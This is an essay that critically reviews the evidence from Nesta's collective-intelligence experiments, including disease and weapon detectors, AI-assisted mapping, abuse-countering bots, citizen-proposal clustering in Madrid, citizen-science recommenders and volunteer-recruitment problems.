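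This result is promising for places with few specialists, but Nesta reports only a single accuracy figure. A clinic would need to know the rates of missed cases and false alarms separately, because missing a case of malaria is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The method also suits only diseases whose signs fit in a small picture.

In one experiment, Swansea University and partners including the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN) wanted to find a British-made cluster munition in an archive of videos that witnesses had filmed in Yemen. Too few images of the weapon existed to train a detector, so the team made more by building a 3D model from a handful of photographs, placing it in simulated landscapes and varying the light and camera angle. The detector could process 5,750 videos a day. Nesta estimated that it would get through the whole archive in 8 to 10 days, while a human analyst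 would need 400 days.

That estimate leaves out the time experts would need to check what the detector flagged. The figures imply an archive of roughly 50,000 videos and an analyst who watches about 125 a day. Checking the false alarms would take the analyst another four days if the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the videos, or 40 days if it wrongly flagged 10 per cent. The process would still be far quicker than watching everything, and would spare people a lot of distressing footage.

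A more serious question is how many real munitions the detector would miss. When Nesta published its report in June 2020, the team was still measuring accuracy and planned to photograph 3D-printed copies of the weapon as test images. GLAN had already sent the UK Government a dossier in August 2019, calling for an end to licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia for use in Yemen. The dossier combined online footage with evidence compiled by the Yemeni group Mwatana. Nesta credits the project's secure storage system with helping GLAN and Mwatana work together on the dossier, but does not show that the detector found any of the evidence in it.

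### When AI help gets in the way

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers edit. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which uses it for disaster relief, tested an editor in which AI draws outlines of buildings on satellite images and a person accepts or rejects each one. The team randomly assigned 24 beginners and 48 experienced mappers to this editor or the usual one, for hour-long sessions mapping San Francisco and rural Uganda.

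With AI, beginners produced 82 per cent more data, but its quality hardly changed, so they also added more bad data to the map. Experienced mappers became slower and less accurate. Bo Percival, the organisation's technology director, thought they had to unlearn old habits and would improve with time. That is plausible, but an hour is too short to tell. The AI may also have been part of the problem, since it repeated errors in its training data. A model trained on terraced houses in San Francisco can also easily fail on huts in Uganda.

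Faster mapping also caused a backlog among the people who check new entries. Percival warned that the map has no way to favour local knowledge, so an AI outline can replace one drawn by someone who has visited the building. In response to these problems, one of Nesta's six priorities in 2021 was to study how new tools fit into established ways of working and to train the people who use them. The advice is sensible, but testing Percival's explanation would mean following experienced mappers for weeks to see whether they regained their old speed and accuracy.

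Participants in a smaller experiment by the design collective neu also had difficulty with an unfamiliar tool. In four-hour sessions, they tried to think of ways to reduce plastic pollution or support an ageing population. Some used a search engine that offered unexpected results, and others used an ordinary one. Judges rated the first group's ideas only negligibly higher. The trial was inconclusive because participants needed time to make sense of the odd suggestions and some used Google despite instructions not to.

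### Was the bot better than the volunteers?

Samurai Labs, a Polish company that makes software for detecting online abuse, made the strongest case that people were the weak part of a team. Its AI scanned Reddit for six months and alerted 20 volunteers to personal attacks. The volunteers replied, appealing either to empathy ("think how they must feel") or to a norm ("people here don't behave like that"). Attacks fell significantly more after the appeals to norms. But many volunteers wrote repetitive replies, some dropped out, and some found the constant abuse distressing. The company concluded that a bot would be more efficient.

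The company compared the volunteers with James, a chatbot it had run earlier on a single "men's rights" forum. James posed as an ordinary user, had more than 100,000 possible replies and reduced attacks by 20 per cent. It spent eight months on that forum, long enough for the regulars to get used to it, while the volunteers appeared as strangers in discussions all over Reddit. James may have done better because the community knew it, and a human regular might have done better still. Maria Dowgiałło, a psychologist on the team, mentioned this difference.

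A fair trial would randomly assign the attacks the AI finds in the same forums to a volunteer, a bot or nobody. Until someone runs one, the case for the bot rests mainly on cost and on sparing people from abuse, which are good reasons even if its replies are no more persuasive. A bot that acts alone also has nobody to catch its mistakes. Samurai Labs gives its detector's precision as over 93 per cent, so up to 7 in 100 of the comments it flags are not attacks. The company's next product was a mixed system, a bot on the chat service Discord that suggests actions to the community's own moderators.

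### Mixed teams against AI alone

Nesta wrote in 2021 that AI-only teams often outperform mixed ones, and that some of its own experiments appeared to show this. Those experiments support the claim only weakly. Samurai Labs compared two different settings. In the Brussels game, all-agent groups did better than mixed groups, but there were few groups of either kind.

Later research provides a better test. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies of people working with generative AI, then combined the results of 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But people and AI together did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever of the two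 was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 in the same researchers' 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

This is a demanding standard, since people often do not know beforehand whether they or the AI will do better. Falling short of it does not mean that AI alone always wins, because people did better than the AI in some experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, working together raised performance by 0.46 over people alone where people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. Nesta's remark therefore holds mainly for tasks at which AI is already stronger, and there are many more of those than in 2021. The evidence in medicine is less settled. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not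 consistently beat AI alone, and called the evidence preliminary.

The same observation led Nesta to another of its priorities, more research on AI that cooperates with people. It argued that because AI has well-known risks, people should stay involved even where a machine scores higher. Accuracy figures cannot determine whether that is right, but they can help identify ways to involve people with less loss of accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, as in Spotlab's project, though they caution that other features of those experiments could be responsible. Collecting independent answers, as on Human Dx, is also promising. Comparing such designs properly requires testing the AI alone, which only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis did.

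## What gets people to take part, and do digital tools help?

Any design that keeps people involved needs enough of them to join and stay. Fourteen of the 27 experiments in the first two rounds either tried to solve this problem or encountered it. The other four insights in Nesta's 2020 report, on self-organising crowds, digital democracy, rewards for crowdworkers and recommendations for volunteers, came from these experiments.

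### Rescuing bread in Hong Kong

Hong Kong Baptist University and the Foodlink Foundation collected unsold bread from a chain of 240 bakeries. Nine in ten of the bakeries close within half an hour of one another, and nobody knows how much bread a shop will have left until near closing time. Between 20 and 30 per cent of shops sell out. Under the usual system, charities briefed volunteers in person, gave each a fixed route and helped them over WhatsApp, and fewer than one in a hundred volunteers kept coming back.

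The university's platform, Breadline, showed volunteers which bakeries had bread and how much. Volunteers chose their own bakeries, and each bakery disappeared from the list once someone claimed it. Over 12 runs, 87 volunteers made 280 pickups and saved 3,671 loaves, or about 42 each.

Nesta describes the result variously as a fourfold increase in food rescued and a fourfold increase in volunteer efficiency. The second description is correct, because the figure compares the average amount each volunteer picked up under the two systems. The total would have risen fourfold only if the number of volunteers had stayed the same. Nesta does not give the old average, but its figures imply it was about ten loaves per volunteer.

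Avoiding empty shops can explain only part of this. If 30 per cent of stops had been wasted, replacing them with useful ones would have increased the amount collected by about 43 per cent. Volunteers probably gained more by going to the shops with the most bread, sometimes changing their route, and by collecting from bakeries that no charity had claimed. They had previously lacked the information to do either.

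Nesta advised organisers to "let the crowd self-organise", but a coordinator with the same stock figures might have planned equally good routes. The team also changed how it recruited and briefed volunteers when it shared the figures, so the effects of these changes cannot be separated. The experiment was too short to show whether more volunteers stayed. For a charity with a similar problem, the cheapest first step is to show volunteers what there is to collect.

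### Finding similar ideas in Madrid

Madrid's city council runs a website where residents propose policies and vote for one another's ideas. It uses Consul, free software that more than 100 institutions have adopted. Over 430,000 people submitted some 26,000 proposals, but in recent years only two won the 27,000 votes needed for the council to consider them. One reason may be that people who want the same thing split their votes among many similar proposals. Residents can label their proposals with tags, but most choose broad ones such as "environment".

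In *Citizen Participation and Machine Learning for a Better Democracy*, Arana-Catania, van Lier and colleagues (2021) describe trying to group similar proposals with topic modelling, a method that finds words that tend to occur together. The software starts with a large table that has a row for each proposal and a column for each word. It then finds two smaller tables that roughly reproduce the large one when multiplied together. One gives each proposal a score on each of 40 topics, and the other links each topic to its typical words. Nobody chooses the topics in advance. One topic's typical words were "underground", "line", "bus", "lift" and "stop".

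The top five words from each of the 40 topics made 200 possible tags, and the software gave each proposal the five that suited it best. The topic scores also serve as coordinates for measuring how far apart two proposals are. If there were only two topics, transport and housing, a bus lane might score 4 and 0, a longer metro line 4 and 1, and cheaper rents 0 and 4. The bus lane is 1 unit from the metro line and about 5.7 from cheaper rents, so the metro line would come first in the bus lane's list of related proposals.

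The team had planned to try this on Madrid's live site. After a change of ruling party, the city downgraded the department responsible for participation, and the team moved the test to a digital culture centre. There, 14 people looked for four proposals similar to one they had been given. They took an average of 381 seconds with residents' own tags, 225 seconds with the automatic tags and 157 seconds with the lists of related proposals.

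The group was small, but each person used both versions of the site and the researchers saw the same pattern of improvement in every participant, so the saving is probably real. The study may overstate it, though, because the researchers started from the most typical proposal in each topic, which is the easiest kind for topic modelling to match. Other features worked less well. People rated the automatic summaries of comments only 3.11 out of 5 for relevance, because some of the extracts were poor.

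Nesta's advice to use AI to help people find similar ideas is reasonable if the goal is to find them. Arana-Catania and colleagues originally hypothesised that more proposals would reach the council's threshold, which a laboratory test could not show. People who find a rival version of their idea still have to agree to support it. Next, they wanted to randomly assign visitors on a public site to the old or new version, and were discussing a live trial with UK local authorities.

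HURIDOCS tried a related technique, searching by meaning, so that a search for "education" would also find "schools". It compared five algorithms, and one trained on human rights law was the best at keyword searches. Five people then tried the tool, but their jobs and experience differed too much to show whether it made their work easier.

### Getting officials to reply

CitizenLab runs another platform that cities use to collect ideas. Officials in Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands told the company that following up on residents' contributions took too long. CitizenLab first built ordinary office tools: a page showing all new comments, a way to assign each idea to a civil servant with reminders, and reply templates for groups of similar ideas. Between December 2018 and December 2019, the share of ideas that received feedback rose from 35 to 84 per cent.

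The tools probably helped, given the size and timing of the rise, although there was no control group. But some of the new replies came from templates, and Nesta does not report whether residents found them useful or whether cities adopted more of their ideas.

CitizenLab had set out to show what language software could do, but its clearest result was that a reminder and a template can help a lot. The AI features were meant to flag harmful comments, sort ideas by subject and group similar ones, but the company ran out of time to test them fully. In seven interviews, most city administrators preferred better manual tools, partly because they wanted to feel in control. The grouping feature seemed promising. Two cities that were writing new strategies had been fitting residents' ideas into plans they already had, and the automatic groups revealed needs they had missed.

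### Matching volunteers with projects

SciStarter, a website for citizen scientists, lists about 3,000 projects, but most of its active users contribute to only one. The University of Edinburgh tested whether personal recommendations would encourage them to try others. The most successful method was matrix factorisation, which resembles topic modelling but uses people's past activity instead of words.

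The method starts with a table of users and projects that records who has taken part in what. Most of the cells are empty. The software assigns each user and each project a few numbers, chosen so that multiplying and adding them reproduces the known entries as closely as possible. It then uses these numbers to estimate the empty cells. If a user has 0.9 and 0.1 and a project has 0.8 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.75. A project with 0.1 and 0.9 would get only 0.18, so the site would recommend the first. The numbers have no set meaning, though they may reflect, say, a taste for astronomy or for working outdoors.

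Nesta reports on a 41-day trial with five groups of 25 people. Precision is the share of recommended projects that people then clicked on or joined.

| Projects shown | Actions in those projects | Actions in other projects | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 62 | 64 | 11.4% |
| Favourites of similar users | 42 | 37 | 11.3% |
| Similar to the user's past projects | 16 | 56 | 2.9% |
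| Most popular | 39 | 29 | 9.1% |
| SciStarter's usual promotions (control) | 16 | 29 | 9.3% |

The difference in precision between matrix factorisation and the control group is small. The difference in activity is much larger, but with 25 people in a group, one or two very active people could account for much of it. In *Intelligent Recommendations for Citizen Science*, Dayan, Gal and colleagues describe a longer run of three months with 42 or 43 people per group. Clicks did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got personal recommendations did significantly more in the recommended projects than people who saw popular or promoted ones.

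They may not have done more overall, however. In the longer run, the matrix factorisation group did significantly less than the control group in projects that the site had not recommended, so some of their activity may have moved from those projects to recommended ones. Dayan and colleagues also found that all five groups, including the control group and the other group without personal recommendations, were active more often than past users had been. The differences among the five groups were not significant. People who logged on during the trial may have been keener than the average past user, and all had received an email about the new AI feature.

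Nesta thought that matrix factorisation did well because it introduced people to less popular projects. Sultan, Segal and colleagues tested this idea more directly in a 2023 follow-up with over 2,000 users, *Online Evaluation of Tail Project Boosting in Citizen Science*. They compared SciStarter's recommender with a version that moved relevant but little-known projects up the list. People were about as likely to click on a recommendation in either case, so the new version shifted attention to neglected projects without reducing the total. But people still clicked more on the popular projects within the lists, so obscurity does not seem to be what attracts volunteers. A stronger reason to recommend little-known projects is that they gain more from one extra volunteer than famous projects do.

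SciStarter kept the recommender, and a later version of *Intelligent Recommendations for Citizen Science* (Ben Zaken, Gal and colleagues, 2021) reported that it was reaching hundreds of users a week. Few of the other experiments led to a tool in regular use.

Just One Giant Lab and the Open Humans Foundation also wanted to match projects with patients who do their own medical research. When COVID-19 arrived, more than 3,000 people joined their online community in March and April 2020, before the automatic matching system was ready. One group built a working tool that looks for early signs of illness in data from wearable devices. Another, with too many marketers and too few software developers, tried and failed to diagnose COVID-19 from the sound of coughs. Many volunteers left within months. Once the matching system was ready in early 2021, directing people to projects that needed their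 skills made them significantly more likely to take part.

### Paying the crowd

The University of Southampton planned to study how to keep people analysing drone footage for disaster relief after media attention fades, according to Nesta's *Experiments in combining human and machine intelligence for social good*, which announced the first grants. The team could not keep enough people for a long study. Instead, it paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label tweets about three hurricanes.

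In the pay experiment, workers received $0.80, $1.05 or $1.30 per task, equivalent to about $4.80, $6.50 or $7.80 an hour. The lowest-paid group did at least as much work as the others and was significantly less likely than the highest-paid group to submit false or unfinished answers. Nesta suggests that the lowest-paid workers may have needed to do more tasks to earn the same amount, or that money may have made people less willing to help.

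The range of pay was narrow, and even the top rate was only a little above the US minimum wage. Nesta notes that workers did not know the specific amounts on offer, so pay probably could not have affected their effort before the first payment arrived. The experiment is weak evidence against paying crowdworkers properly, and there are reasons to do so other than accuracy.

Workers also said they preferred repeating one kind of task to switching between several. That makes sense for people paid per task, because practice makes them faster. Volunteers helping after a hurricane may care more about variety, learning something or seeing that their work is useful. Nesta warns that the findings may not carry over to volunteers, and its headline rightly mentions only crowdworkers.

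In another test, workers labelled a picture and then saw either other workers' answers or an expert's. Forty-one per cent changed their answer to match their peers, but only 26 per cent did so to match the expert. Trusting peers more than an expert could easily spread mistakes, since accuracy was generally low and for many tasks at most one worker had the right answer. A project that uses peer feedback should first check that most of the peers are right.

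### Changing habits together

Umbrellium, a design studio, asked 46 people in East London to help reduce air pollution. For four months from January 2021, the participants chose from a menu of 15 actions, such as switching off lights, taking public transport or eating vegan food, and reported each week what they had done. There were six groups. Members of the connected groups could text each other and take over one another's pledges, while people in the control group had only the menu and regular feedback.

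The connected groups saved an average of 1,600 kilograms of carbon dioxide each, compared with 400 for the control group. They needed more staff time and text messages, but still saved 2.22 kilograms per pound spent, compared with 1.08. These figures imply that each connected group cost roughly £720 and the control group roughly £370.

These results are self-reported, and people whose neighbours are waiting to hear about their vegan week have more reason to exaggerate than people who report only to researchers. Nesta also refers to the control group in the singular. If there was only one, with perhaps eight members, a few unenthusiastic people could explain much of the gap. Carbon dioxide is also a poor measure of success for an air quality project, because a vegan diet mainly reduces emissions on farms and does little for the air beside a main road in Tower Hamlets.

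Swisscontact found a similar effect among farmers in three Bolivian communities, who reported pests and crop diseases through an online system while small weather stations improved their local forecasts. Farmers who reported were more likely to act on warnings, for example by checking their crops or applying pest repellent. Their harvest losses were not significantly lower, but a reduction is hard to show in a single disrupted season.

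The Italian institute IEIIT-CNR tried to use "positive deviants", people who do unusually well in the same circumstances as others. It wanted to bring together patients who controlled their diabetes well and patients who were struggling, in small discussion groups. Two universities had to approve the plan, and then approve it again when the team reworded its invitations. By July 2021, only three of the six groups had met. Participants liked the meetings, and some asked for weekly sessions, but Nesta reports no effect on their health.

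Nesta made tools that encourage "positive collective behaviours" one of its priorities in 2021, citing these London and diabetes experiments and Nottingham's game about shared resources. The idea that people persist longer with others is plausible, and the London result is a good reason to run a larger trial. That trial should use meter readings, travel records or blood tests where possible, and check whether the new habits last after the researchers leave.

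### When too few people came

The Behavioural Insights Team worked with Eedi, a maths homework website, to analyse 14,649 comments that teachers had left for pupils. The team picked out a few that preceded unusually large improvements between two quizzes. With so many comments, some would have preceded a big improvement by luck, so the team then needed teachers to try the chosen ones with other pupils. The website suggested them beside the relevant questions, but only two per cent of teachers used the feedback feature. An email explaining how the team had identified the best comments did not significantly change how much feedback teachers left.

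In Iraq, the migration agency IOM asked displaced people to check its index of conditions in the places they had left. The index relies on more than 2,000 local informants, such as community leaders and officials, who may not know what young women or farmers think. About 700 people answered an online survey that IOM offered to the 100,000 followers of its Facebook page. They agreed with the informants about security, housing and jobs, but not about business and reconciliation. The disagreements are worth investigating, but people who follow an aid agency on Facebook and choose to answer may differ from other displaced Iraqis.

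Twenty young residents of Kajiado County helped Kenya Flying Labs map toilets, water points and waste sites for a model meant to predict cholera. But the county had no confirmed cases in 2020 and no past records to test the model against. Permits for the team's drones also came too late, so it used less detailed satellite images. This was partly bad luck, but the design was risky from the start because the area covered only two wards, where even one outbreak would have shown little about whether the model could predict the next.

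The pandemic made matters worse for most of the second-round teams. Umbrellium had hoped for 80 participants, the diabetes groups had to meet on Zoom, and IOM could not interview people face to face. Because of lockdown, the Bolivian project missed the winter, the season for which it had planned most of its alerts. But Eedi and Southampton had struggled to engage people in the first round, most of which took place before the pandemic. Nesta was therefore right to treat recruitment as a lasting problem and make it a research priority.

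Nesta saw games as a promising way to get people to take part, pointing to Spotlab and Dovetail Labs. Dovetail's website, Emojify, let people try to fool software that claims to read emotions from faces. It had 15,207 visits in four weeks, helped by press coverage in several countries. But a visit may last only seconds, and since most people who gave feedback remained sceptical of the technology, it is unclear whether the site changed anyone's mind. Spotlab reached schoolchildren through workshops in their schools, where recruitment is easier. Neither team tested whether its game attracted more people or kept them longer than a plain version of the same task. Paying people may also help. Samurai Labs offered gift cards after its volunteers kept leaving, but Nesta does not say how well these worked.

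There is stronger evidence for Nesta's priority of building better partnerships. SciStarter and CitizenLab already had users and could start using a successful tool immediately, while the Consul team lost its live trial when its partner in Madrid lost political backing. But an established platform is not always enough, as Eedi also had a working website with plenty of teachers. Before paying for a trial on an existing platform, a funder should ask how many people already use the feature that the researchers want to improve.
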